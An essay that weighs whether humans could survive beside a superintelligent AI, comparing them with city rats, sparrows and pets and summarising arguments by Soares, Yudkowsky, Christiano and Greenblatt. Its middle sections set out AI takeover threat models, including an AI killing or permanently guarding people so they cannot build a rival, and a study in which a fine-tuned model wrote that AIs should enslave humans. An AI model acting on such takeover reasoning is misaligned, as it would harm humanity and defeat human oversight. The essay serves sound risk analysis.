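People bred pigeons for meat and dung and to carry messages. Then chicken became cheap, farmers bought synthetic fertilizer, and the telegraph and radio replaced messenger pigeons. Unlike horses, pigeons stayed common after people stopped needing them. Feral pigeons live in most of the world's cities, probably in the hundreds of millions, though nobody has a reliable count.

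Pigeons could already do most of what their keepers did for them. Their wild ancestors nest on cliffs, and window ledges are a good substitute. They can live on spilled grain and bread, and they feed their chicks on "crop milk", a secretion from the parent's throat, so they don't need to find insects. Many also breed for most of the year, a trait people probably encouraged when they kept pigeons for meat. Some fancy breeds would not have managed without keepers, because breeders gave them such short beaks that they struggle to feed their own young, and fanciers have to use other pigeons as foster parents.

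House sparrows, by contrast, have declined. They remained common when English parishes and farmers' clubs paid for dead sparrows, and their numbers fell steeply after people had largely stopped killing them. The naturalist Max Nicholson counted 2,603 in London's Kensington Gardens in 1925. Observers counted 544 there in 1975 and 8 in 2000. Burns and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the European Union had lost about 247 million house sparrows since 1980, roughly half the population.

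Sparrows may have first declined in cities because horses disappeared, since they ate the oats that spilled from nosebags and the undigested grain in dung. Later, farmers left less spilled grain in their fields, and builders sealed the gaps under roofs where sparrows nest. Adult sparrows eat seeds, but their chicks need insects, which are scarce where people pave gardens and spray plants. When Will Peach and colleagues supplied mealworms to sparrow colonies in London, more chicks survived to leave the nest, but the number of breeding adults hardly rose. This suggests that a shortage of insects explains only part of the decline, and disease and predators may also matter. A commensal bird can lose most of its population without anyone trying to get rid of it.

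### When removal outpaces breeding

A standard equation for population growth shows how food and killing combine:

change in N per month = r × N × (1 − N/K) − c × N

N is the number of rats. The growth rate r is births minus natural deaths, per rat per month, when food is plentiful. The capacity K is the number of rats that the available waste and shelter can support. The removal rate c is the share of the rats that people kill each month. The population holds steady when growth equals removal, which gives:

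steady population = K × (1 − c/r)

The values below are only illustrative. In the first row, a small population with plenty of food grows by about 25 percent a month.

| Policy | r | K | c | Steady population | Rats killed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.25 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Moderate poisoning | 0.25 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Heavy poisoning | 0.25 | 100,000 | 0.20 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
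| Moderate poisoning, half the waste | 0.25 | 50,000 | 0.10 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Moderate poisoning and contraceptive bait | 0.15 | 100,000 | 0.10 | 33,000 | 3,300 |
| Removal faster than breeding | 0.25 | 100,000 | 0.30 | 0 | 0, once none are left |

The population survives only while c is smaller than r, but below that limit a city can kill rats indefinitely. Under moderate poisoning it kills 72,000 a year, more than are alive at any one time. The number of dead rats is a poor measure of success because heavy poisoning leaves far fewer rats but also kills fewer each month. If the city stops heavy poisoning, the population climbs from 20,000 to 80,000 in about eleven months.

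This also helps explain why hunting wiped out so many large mammals but not rats. Even with plenty of food, elephants increase by only about 6 percent a year, or 0.5 percent a month. If people killed 1 percent of each species every month, the rats in this example would decline by 4 percent and then hold steady, while the elephants would die out.

Basel, Switzerland, tried to reduce its pigeon population first by killing the birds and then by cutting their food supply. The biologist Daniel Haag-Wackernagel reported that the city killed about 100,000 pigeons between 1961 and 1985, roughly a fifth of the population each year, and still had about 20,000. The city then campaigned against feeding pigeons, and their numbers fell by about half within a few years. It also kept removing some birds and eggs, so the reduced food supply may not account for the whole drop.

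Evidence from rats is similar. New York greatly increased its use of poison between 2014 and 2019, but rat sightings kept rising. Around the start of 2024, the city required buildings in some areas to put rubbish in containers instead of bags, and early figures suggest that rat complaints there fell. In Chicago, volunteers are trying to slow the rats' population growth with a bait that reduces fertility in both sexes. The scheme in the Albany Park neighbourhood cost about $12,000 for 40 bait boxes. Other neighbourhoods reported a difference after three to six months, but without similar untreated streets for comparison, it is hard to know how much the bait contributed.

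The equation leaves out two things that make eradication harder. The last few rats are the hardest to catch, so c tends to fall as the population shrinks. New rats can also arrive from outside. To get rid of rats for good, people have to kill them in every part of the area faster than they breed, and then keep others out.

### Places that got rid of their rats

Alberta acted early against brown rats, which had spread across neighbouring Saskatchewan at about 24 km a year and reached Alberta's eastern border in 1950. Between June 1952 and July 1953, a private firm put 63,600 kg of arsenic powder under 8,000 buildings on 2,700 farms. The programme cost $152,670 for 1952–53, or about $57 a farm, and poisoned some livestock and pets. The province then turned to inspectors, who checked every property in a strip 29 km wide along 600 km of the border. Infestations still rose from one in 1950 to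 573 in 1955, and did not fall sharply until after 1959. Inspectors now confirm one to five a year.

Geography helped, because the rats could not cross the nearly empty hills to the south or the forest to the north. The law also helped by requiring every Alberta landowner to act, since a farmer who kills all his rats will soon have more if his neighbour does nothing. The border municipalities objected that they were paying to protect the whole province, and by 1975 the provincial government was covering the full cost.

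*Alberta marks 75 years of rat-free status* explains that "rat-free" means the province has no resident rat population. Individual rats still arrive on vehicles. The province confirmed 47 rats in 2025 from more than 800 reports, according to Western Standard's *YOU DIRTY RAT*.

Rats had spread along nearly two-thirds of the coast of South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic. *Success in South Georgia* describes how conservationists dropped poisoned bait in three phases between 2011 and 2016, then spent six months looking for survivors. They declared the island free of rodents in 2018. The project covered 108,723 hectares and cost £10 million, according to nen.press' *Rodents no more*, or about £92 a hectare. Hardly anyone lives on South Georgia, so the team could spread poison from helicopters, and the surrounding sea makes it hard for rats to return.

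New Zealand, a country of five million people, wants to do the same nationwide. Its Predator Free 2050 programme, which began in 2016, aims to eradicate rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels, mainly to save native birds. In March 2026 the government added feral cats to the list in the Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026). For now, most of the work keeps predator numbers low rather than eradicating them. One goal for 2030 is to clear a single city. The strategy still calls for a costed plan for the whole country.

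The small town of Russell is close to eliminating its rats. About 98 percent of landowners on its peninsula support the project, which has cleared rats from around 1,000 hectares using 7,500 traps and 10,500 bait stations. Some owners joined to protect kiwi and others to protect their property; rats had wrecked one resident's $80,000 BMW. But rats still arrive by boat or swim across, according to the Department of Conservation's *Landowner support key to Predator Free Russell success* (2026).

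Clearing cities costs more. The Department of Conservation is putting NZ$5.5 million over five years into clearing 18,500 hectares of Wellington (*Wellington Te Whanganui-a-Tara to lead next phase of Predator Free 2050*, 2026). That is about NZ$300 a hectare, and only part of the total funding. Auckland is getting NZ$10 million over five years (New Zealand Government, *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau*, 2026). The Wellington project calculates that its second phase returns $2.49 in benefits for each dollar, up from $1.29 in the first, but these figures depend on how it values birdlife and avoided damage.

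Removing these animals can also do unexpected harm. In 1958 the Chinese government told people to kill tree sparrows, close relatives of the house sparrow, because they ate grain. People killed enormous numbers of them, insects that the sparrows would have eaten damaged the crops, and the government dropped sparrows from its list of pests in 1960.

Richardson and colleagues think most cities will never eradicate their rats. Rats cause an estimated $27 billion of damage a year in the United States, but cities have not been persuaded to pay to kill them all and keep others out. Rats therefore remain abundant because people leave waste and removal is expensive, but removal may become cheaper. New Zealand is exploring genetic methods of pest control and will test AI-enabled traps around Dunedin, according to the New Zealand Government's *New investment to boost Otago predator control* (2026).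 If such tools become cheap enough, city rats could disappear as those on South Georgia did, even if people throw away as much food as before.

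## Whether humans could live on what an AI leaves over

Humans might live beside a more capable AI as city rats live beside people, without serving it or being liked by it. For that to happen, the AI would have to leave resources that people could live on, people would have to do little harm to its aims, and the AI would have to lose more than it gained by removing them.

For an AI that is indifferent to people, these conditions amount to a simple rule:

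tolerate humans if R + H < C

Whether an AI would remove people depends on what it would gain by using the resources they live on, how much harm it expects from them, and how hard they would be to remove. Humans would gain almost nothing by taking the food scraps that city rats live on. The rats do a lot of harm, but removing them all would take more effort than it's worth. On the island of South Georgia, people were able to remove the rats because helicopters could spread poison bait and the sea kept new rats from arriving.

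### Species that people leave alone

One hopeful argument rests on the observation that most relations between unequal species don't end in destruction. Some benefit both species, as with people and honeybees. In others, the stronger species avoids the weaker one, as when swimmers who might be stung by jellyfish swim somewhere else because that is easier than exterminating them. In most, the stronger species is indifferent, as people usually are to plankton. On this argument, an AI's greater ability would not make destruction more likely, because it would make both avoiding and killing humans easier.

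How reassuring this is depends on which species one counts. If plankton count, destruction is rare. But humans are large land mammals, a group that has lost around half its species in the last 50,000 years. No single comparison group is obviously the right one. Zach Freitas-Groff collected such groups for forecasting in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), and he concedes that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented".

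A bigger problem for the claim about ability is that avoidance removes the harm two species do each other but doesn't help when one has something the other wants. Whalers mostly left blue and fin whales alone because the whales swam too fast for men in rowing boats, not because people tolerated them. That changed when steam-powered ships and explosive harpoons arrived in the nineteenth century.

### What an AI would gain by killing people

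Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern for humans would destroy them. One of his reasons is that living things contain energy. The Sun has far more, but the AI could take both. It would leave the biosphere alone only if the energy there were worth less than the effort of collecting it.

Soares recalls, without having rechecked it, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land. The world's plants contain around 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 1.6 × 10²² joules. This is more than 25 years of humanity's present energy use, so an AI still confined to Earth could have reason to burn them, although the Sun gives off as much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of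 a second.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have estimated how much an AI would gain by killing humans. His own guess was that it would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought keeping Earth habitable would mainly delay the AI, probably by closer to a month than a year. Because the universe is expanding, a later start puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but a month's delay loses very few.

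With so little at stake, Christiano thinks, even a tiny preference about humans would decide the matter. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and human societies spend far more than that on goals they don't rank highly. If V is the value an AI places on leaving people alone, the rule becomes:

tolerate humans if R + H < C + V

Soares answered that his essay was only about an utterly indifferent AI, for which V is zero, so the two men were partly arguing about different AIs. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he thought it might then replace humans with a version it preferred, much as people who protect nature might redesign it to suit their own tastes, and he didn't count that as survival.

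V could also come from caution. *Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI, argues that destroying the biosphere and later resurrecting it might take more resources than keeping it. An AI could act on this argument without any affection for people, but only if it thought it might want them back.

### Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight

Earth receives a little under half a billionth (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere. Leaving a hole for Earth would mean giving up that share of the light. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could afford it, but that alone gives him no reason to pay, and the same reasoning applies to the AI.

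Yudkowsky's figure falls within Christiano's range, so they roughly agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity, but they disagree about whether it would have any reason to do so.

The AI could also lose more sunlight than either estimate suggests, because Earth moves. If the AI left a fixed gap along Earth's whole orbit, it would take up about one part in 24,000 of the sphere, roughly 90,000 times as much as a hole that followed the planet. Collectors further out could catch most of the light that missed Earth, but someone would have to design and maintain the system for people's benefit.

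On this point the comparison with rats supports Yudkowsky. People leave food in bins because they have no use for it, not because it is a small part of what they own. An AI that built a Dyson sphere around the sun could use the half-billionth of sunlight that reaches Earth just as well as the rest. Solar panels today typically generate as much energy as it took to make them within a year or two, so a patient AI would gain by collecting Earth's share too. The sphere would give off infrared heat, but people can't grow crops with that.

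An AI with modest aims might not build a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), adds that an AI with many goals would have a use for unlimited resources if even one of those goals could never be completely satisfied. Even a simple goal could be of this kind, because the AI could always use more resources to make sure it had achieved it.

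At least one of many AIs would plausibly be this ambitious, but it is much less certain that all of them would be. The ambitious one would then have to outgrow the others or make deals with them, and some of them might object to losing Earth.

### Habitat destroyed as a side effect

An AI could kill people without gaining anything from their deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares use chimpanzees as an example, as Russell uses gorillas. Chimpanzees are endangered because people wanted their land and timber, even though many people try to protect them. An AI's industry would start on Earth, even if most of it later moved into space. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect".

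Christiano also thinks that pollution from rapid industrial growth is a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Waste heat alone could be dangerous. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so if fusion-powered machines added another 10 percent, the temperature would rise by a factor of 1.1^¼, or about 2.4 percent. Earth's radiating temperature is 255 kelvin, so it would warm by about 6°C. Producing that much heat would take around 600 times humanity's present energy use. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little over nine years.

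An AI would have its own reason to move heavy industry off the planet as heat built up, since its machines also need cooling. But machines can work at temperatures that would ruin harvests, so the AI might move the industry too late to protect people's food supply.

An AI could lose much more by sparing people if it has rivals. Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month, and one of them stops growing for a month to protect human habitat. It ends up half the size of its rival, so its share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. An AI without rivals might lose less than a billionth of its resources from the same delay. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares expects such conflicts to be short, because he thinks one AI would quickly gain a decisive lead.

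### How humans differ from rats

The most important difference is that rats cannot build anything that would threaten people's position, whereas humans who have built one superintelligent AI could build another. Suppose the first AI estimates a one-in-a-million chance that people will create a rival that takes a tenth of its resources. Its expected loss is a ten-millionth of its resources, more than 200 times the value of Earth's sunlight, so H would matter far more than R.

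Soares argues that killing people would be easier than monitoring them all, because some would try to evade the monitoring. Another participant in the discussion replied that an AI could spare several superintelligent guards for each person. Ten guards for every person, at 100 watts per guard, would use about 8 trillion watts, which is less than half of the world's present energy use and about 2 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output. An AI could also take control of the factories that make advanced chips. Soares's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that has only just gained power and can't yet guard everyone. Later, the AI would have the resources to tolerate people, but they would live under constant guard and without advanced computers.

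Slow breeding makes humans, like elephants, easier to wipe out than rats. Even the fastest-growing national populations have rarely grown by more than about 4 percent a year. If an AI's activities killed 1 percent of people every month, humanity would halve in under nine years even if it otherwise grew at that rate. But slow breeding also makes humans less of a nuisance. Cities have to keep killing rats because the survivors quickly replace the dead, whereas people would not soon outgrow land that an AI set aside for them.

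Humans' large needs would make it harder for them to live on an AI's leftovers, at least on Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would keep everyone alive, though this counts only the energy in their food. The world's cropland receives around 360 kilowatts of sunlight per person, thousands of times what a body uses, and people also need clean air, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures. A rat can get all it needs from a drain and a bin. People could get by with much less if something supplied them with food in sealed shelters, but they would then depend on deliberate provision rather than leftovers.

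Visibility mostly counts against humans too. Rats live in walls and sewers and come out at night, so the last few are hard to catch. Cities and farms are visible from space, and even people in hiding need food and give off heat. Finding them would therefore add little to C. On the other hand, people poison rats indiscriminately partly because they can't tell which ones will chew through a cable. An AI that could see what people were doing could stop the few who were building a rival and leave the rest unharmed.

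Unlike rats, humans can bargain. They could promise not to build another AI, accept inspections or surrender. But a promise on behalf of eight billion people is hard to keep, and an AI that could enforce it would hardly need it. Threats are riskier than promises. People with nuclear weapons or control of power stations can threaten serious damage if the AI tries to remove them. This helps as long as the AI can't disarm them, but it also gives the AI a reason to strike as soon as it can. Christiano thinks killing most humans is an especially plausible way for a weak AI to win a conflict, while a very powerful one could make itself safe from people with almost no effort. Threats are therefore most useful, and most dangerous, while the two sides are still fairly evenly matched.

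### Estimates of the chance of survival

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimates what would happen if AIs seized nearly all power against their developers' intentions. Greenblatt thinks that if the AIs had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. On his view, people could not survive just by being tolerated, as rats are.

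But he gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive, such as slight concern for people or an expectation that aliens who cared about humans would pay for their survival. He thinks a small motive would fail about a fifth of the time, because the AIs were impatient or racing each other, or because they never got around to such a minor goal. Human organizations are bad at pursuing goals that hardly matter to them, even cheap ones. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore:

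0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or about 70 percent

Greenblatt adds other dangers, including deaths in the takeover itself and AIs that actively want to kill people. Overall, he puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at around 25 percent and expects about half of all people to die. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though they don't claim certainty.

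One reader who shares many of Greenblatt's intuitions puts the chance that AIs would have even a small motive to keep people alive at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and mostly attributes that chance to possible trade with aliens. Using 12 percent instead of 85 in the calculation lowers the chance that a small motive saves people from about 70 percent to about 10. Nobody has measured either number, and they differ almost entirely because of different judgments about whether an AI that had taken over would have any reason to want people alive.

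## Why people keep companion animals, and whether an AI would keep humans

People keep most pets because they like them, so companion animals are the closest existing parallel to an AI that keeps humans alive out of affection. An AI with that motive might keep people even if they were useless to it and easy to remove. Dogs and cats show how far human affection protects animals and which harms it doesn't prevent.

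### How dogs and cats live

Nobody knows how many dogs there are. Hughes and Macdonald estimated about 700 million in 2013, and Matthew Gompper's estimate a year later went up to almost a billion. Figures from the mammal census imply about 900 million. Harari's figure of 400 million is therefore probably too low. Cats are even harder to count. A common estimate is 220 million with owners and 480 million strays.

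Estimates of how many dogs have owners depend on what counts as an owner. About three-quarters of the world's dogs are usually thought to roam or breed freely, but many of these belong to a household that feeds them. The pet-food company Mars estimated in its State of Pet Homelessness Project (2024) that 362 million dogs and cats across 20 countries, about one in three, lived on the streets or in shelters. The two figures can both be roughly right, because the first includes roaming dogs that have homes.

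Street dogs usually die young. Paul and colleagues (2016) followed 364 puppies born to free-ranging dogs in West Bengal, India. Only 19 percent survived to about seven months, when they could start to breed. People contributed to 63 percent of the deaths, for example by running puppies over or poisoning them.

Some pets lose their homes, and shelters kill many of those that nobody adopts. Shelter Animals Count, which compiles American shelter records, estimates that about 5.8 million dogs and cats entered shelters in 2024 and that shelters killed about 607,000. These totals are partly extrapolated because not every shelter reports. Americans own roughly 164 million dogs and cats, so shelters killed about one for every 270 owned. In the early 1970s, shelters probably killed more than 12 million a year.

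Neutering helped by reducing unwanted litters. Trevejo and colleagues (2011) found that 64 percent of dogs and 82 percent of cats at a large chain of American veterinary hospitals were neutered. In Sweden, where owners mostly keep dogs under close control instead, a 1990s survey found that only 7 percent of dogs were neutered. An American owner may pay for a dog's surgery and grieve when it dies, even though they made sure it would have no descendants.

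Breeding for looks does more direct harm. Flat-faced dogs such as pugs and French bulldogs have short skulls but nearly as much soft tissue in the nose and throat as other dogs, so many struggle to breathe. O'Neill and colleagues (2022) compared pugs with other dogs in British veterinary records. Pugs had 1.9 times the odds of having at least one recorded disorder in a year and 54 times the odds of having obstructed airways.

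Flat-faced dogs also die younger, though it is unclear by how much. Teng and colleagues (2022) put the life expectancy of British French bulldogs at 4.5 years. But the breed had recently become fashionable, so most of the population was young, and the few recorded deaths were mainly of young dogs. McMillan and colleagues (2024), with data on more than 580,000 British dogs, found a median lifespan of 9.8 years for French bulldogs, 11.2 for flat-faced dogs in general, and 12.8 for dogs with medium-length muzzles.

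Packer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs. More than a third said their dog had trouble coping with heat, and a fifth said it had needed surgery for a problem related to its shape. Yet 71 percent rated their dog's health as very good or the best possible. People who love their dogs can fail to see that the features they find appealing are making the dogs ill.

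### Why people like animals that do nothing for them

In 1943 Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, proposed that a large head, a high forehead, round cheeks and big eyes trigger parental care in adults. Glocker and colleagues (2009) tested this by altering photographs of babies. Students found the babies with exaggerated infant features cuter and felt a stronger wish to look after them. Borgi and colleagues (2014) altered the faces of dogs and cats in the same way, and children as young as three preferred the more infant-like versions.

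This preference affects which animals people take home. Waller and colleagues (2013) filmed 27 shelter dogs for two minutes each and counted how often they raised their inner eyebrows, which makes the eyes look larger. By their estimate, a dog that did this five times waited about 50 days for a home, while one that did it 15 times waited about 28 days.

The psychologist John Archer went further in *Why Do People Love Their Pets?* (1997), arguing that pets exploit responses that evolved for the care of children, much as a cuckoo chick exploits the birds that feed it. Animals don't have to intend this, because if people feed the kittens that sound most like babies, those kittens survive and pass on the trait. McComb and colleagues (2009) found that some cats, when they want food, add a high-pitched component to their purr at a frequency similar to a baby's cry. Even people who had never owned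 a cat found these purrs more urgent than ordinary ones.

Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023) names babies and dogs as the obvious candidates for a "superintelligence" that manipulates humans today, since dogs have induced people to buy them toys, clothes and advanced surgery. It adds that the arrangement is less one-sided than it looks, because human preferences have also changed to suit dogs and many owners consider the money well spent.

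The evidence for Archer's claim that dogs and cats evolved to exploit people is weaker. Dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, but it no longer looks like an adaptation to human taste, because researchers have also found it in coyotes and African wild dogs, which nobody has domesticated. It had looked like one in 2019, when Kaminski and colleagues reported that wolves have only traces of the muscle. Calling pets parasites also implies that owners leave fewer descendants because of them, and no one has shown that. In the United States, families with children are more likely than people who live alone to have a dog.

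Practical use better explains why people began keeping some of these animals than why they keep them now. Dogs hunt and guard, and cats catch mice, but few pug owners need a dog for hunting or guarding. Gray and Young (2011) reviewed accounts of 60 societies and found that most had dogs, but fewer than half of the societies with dogs treated them as companions. Many peoples of the Amazon, however, hand-rear young monkeys and parrots they have caught and refuse to eat them, though they hunt adults of the same species. These animals have little practical use, so people can want to care for an animal without needing its work.

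Most owners would say they like the company. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 97 percent of American owners considered their pets part of the family, and about half considered them as much a part of it as the human members. But Gilbey and Tani (2015) reviewed the research and found no convincing evidence that ordinary pets make people less lonely. People may keep pets because they enjoy caring for them, whether or not it improves their lives overall.

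Much of the rest depends on fashion. Ghirlanda and colleagues (2013) compared the popularity of dog breeds in the United States from 1926 to 2005 with their health, lifespan and behaviour. Healthier, longer-lived and better-behaved breeds were no more popular than others, and the popular ones tended to have more inherited disorders.

The evidence best supports the view that people keep pets out of an urge to care for infants, which extends to other species and is directed by fashion. Intelligence alone does not seem to produce pet-keeping. Apes and dolphins rarely adopt animals of other species, and in one of the best-documented cases of such adoption outside captivity, a group of capuchin monkeys in Brazil raised a baby marmoset.

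### Minsky, Wozniak, Musk and Hinton

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that if computers took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. With luck, he reportedly added, the computers might keep people as pets. Minsky later disputed other quotations in the article, including a forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years, but the remark about pets became famous, usually as a warning.

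In March 2015, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wondered whether people would end up as gods, as family pets or as ants that get stepped on. By June he was more cheerful about the prospect, and *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes him as saying that people would want to "be the family pet and be taken care of all the time". He added that he had started feeding his own dog steak and chicken, on the principle of treating others as he would like to be treated.

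Elon Musk also said in 2015 that people might become like pet Labradors if they were lucky, but a year later he told a conference that he didn't love the idea of being a house cat. To avoid that, he proposed connecting human brains to computers. When he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI would protect humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. In a February 2026 interview, he doubted that humans could stay in charge of AIs vastly more intelligent than they were, and again placed his hopes in the AIs' values.

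Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI is closer to Lorenz's theory. His reason, which he gave at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, was that a baby's control over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. On Archer's account, dogs already benefit from such an instinct in people, although it evolved for human children.

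The idea has since reached popular lectures, including *Will You Be AI's Pet?* (Jones, 2026), given at Gresham College in London. In it, the computer scientist Matt Jones describes his two dogs as happy, well fed and free of chores, and contrasts them with their wolf ancestors, which hunted and took risks.

### Where an AI's affection might come from

An AI has no infants to protect, and it did not evolve in a group whose members depended on each other for company. If it liked people, that would have to come from its training or deliberate design.

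One hopeful view is that training on human writing will be enough to make an AI care about humans. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* argues that a superintelligent AI descended from language models will carry the deep structure of human values as part of what it is, rather than as a rule imposed from outside. Such models learn from many accounts of people loving their children, mourning their dogs and trying to save whales. Kanad Chakrabarti wrote *Epistle to the Successor*, an update of an earlier letter by James Miller and colleagues, in the hope that it would also end up in AI training data, though most of its reasons appeal to an AI's self-interest rather than its affection.

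But the same text contains cruelty and contempt, and a model can learn to imitate both. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time. In some answers, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The experiment measured what the model wrote, not what it would do with real power. Still, it shows that a small amount of training unrelated to kindness can change a model's kindly manner.

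Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI will acquire human motives at all. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they discuss the hope that an AI might feel towards people as children feel towards their parents. They point out that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young later care for their parents in only a few species. Humans developed this habit under particular conditions, none of which applies to an AI. Children grew up slowly in large groups, and grandparents who lived longer helped to raise the next generation, so families that looked after their old people left more descendants.

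They add that training tends to produce motives related to its target rather than a desire for the target itself. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people mostly care about things that used to lead to reproduction, such as sex and sweet food.

Pet-keeping supports arguments both that an AI would keep humans and that it wouldn't. People love dogs because a drive that evolved for babies spread to dogs, which share some of babies' features. An AI trained to help people could likewise come to care about them in a way its developers never planned. But an AI's drive could also spread to something other than people. An AI trained to produce satisfied users might come to prefer simulated users, who are easier to satisfy.

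In his reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano says it is quite likely that an AI would end up with some concern for people by accident. He argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that there are many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilization that created it and that it had dealt with. He also allows that it might dislike people. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem of making an AI's goals match what people want.

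An AI could care a little about humans, but not in the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might also hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, and conclude that an AI would have to care about people in precisely the right way.

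Dogs suggest that this standard is too strict. People don't love dogs in exactly the right way, as the breeding of pugs shows, but many dogs still live well. Their owners' love is close enough to what dogs need, partly because dogs and people are both social mammals that enjoy food, warmth and play. Owners also have limited means to change a dog. An AI might have less in common with people and far more power to change them, so a small error in what it cared about could do much more harm.

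### An AI could make something it liked better

People who wanted a friendlier wolf ended up with dogs, which now outnumber wolves by more than a thousand to one. An AI that enjoyed some human quality, such as conversation or humour, might similarly create beings that had more of it instead of keeping humans. This extends the replacement argument from work to affection.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Resources for Chapter 5* that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If so, that presumably applies to providing good company too. According to a summary by Dineen (2026), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, their book argues that people are too flawed for an AI to keep as pets. Soares says that for humans to survive, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than it enjoyed whatever else it could build from the same matter.

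*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues against Musk's hope that an AI would keep humans because it finds them interesting. A superintelligent AI could learn about the world without feeling curiosity, just as a chess program wins without feeling determination. If it did want interesting minds to study, it could build more interesting ones than ours. And if it valued humans as historical relics, it might be satisfied with preserved brains or a digital record.

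People sometimes transfer their affection to manufactured substitutes. Sony sold about 150,000 of its first Aibo robot dogs between 1999 and 2006, and some Japanese owners later held Buddhist funerals for broken ones. But the robots hardly affected demand for real dogs, perhaps because they were poor substitutes.

A better reply is that affection often attaches to a particular individual. Someone choosing a puppy compares it with others, but after ten years she will not exchange it for a prettier, sweeter-tempered dog. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude as reasonable. He argued that people value particular things that already exist, and not only the amount of beauty or goodness in them, so they can rightly refuse to swap a valuable thing for a slightly better one. An AI that had grown up among humans might value them in this way. But its attachment would protect only the people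 it knew, and it could still be choosy about who came next, as dog owners are when they buy another puppy.

### How many humans an affectionate AI would keep

Giant pandas are among the best-loved animals in the world, and their round faces and dark eye patches fit Lorenz's description well. Fewer than 3,000 are alive, including those in captivity. People like pandas enough to prevent their extinction, but not enough to return most of their former habitat.

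An AI that wanted only to preserve the human species could do it with very few people. In a closed population with N breeding members, the share of genetic diversity lost in each generation is about:

loss per generation = 1/(2N)

A population with 500 breeding members loses 0.1 percent of its genetic diversity per generation, or about 10 percent over 100 generations, which for humans is around 2,500 years. With 50 breeding members, it loses 1 percent per generation, or about 63 percent over the same period. The total population usually has to be several times larger than these numbers, because not everyone has children and some people have many more than others. Still, 5,000 people might be enough to preserve most of the diversity, and an AI that could store or edit genes might need fewer.

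Dogs are so much more numerous than pandas because millions of households each want their own. The number of pets depends on three things:

number kept = number of keepers × share that keep any × number per keeper

The United States has about 132 million households. If 45.5 percent of them have dogs, with an average of 1.5 each, there are about 90 million dogs in total. The same formula, applied to AIs keeping humans, gives very different totals depending on whether AIs would behave more like zoos or more like households. These values are only illustrative.

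| Number of separate AIs | Share that keep humans | Humans per keeper | Humans kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 million | 10% | 20 | 2 million |
| 10 billion | 40% | 2 | 8 billion |

The last row requires very widespread affection. Copies of an AI could also share one person's company much more easily than households can share a dog, so they would want fewer people.

Cost would not necessarily limit an AI to keeping a small number of humans. Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their pets, or half a percent of the country's economic output. If AIs ran a far larger economy and spent the same share of it on humans, they could support everyone now alive in comfort. An AI that cared about each living person would also have no reason to reduce eight billion people to 5,000, since that would mean killing or abandoning nearly all of them.

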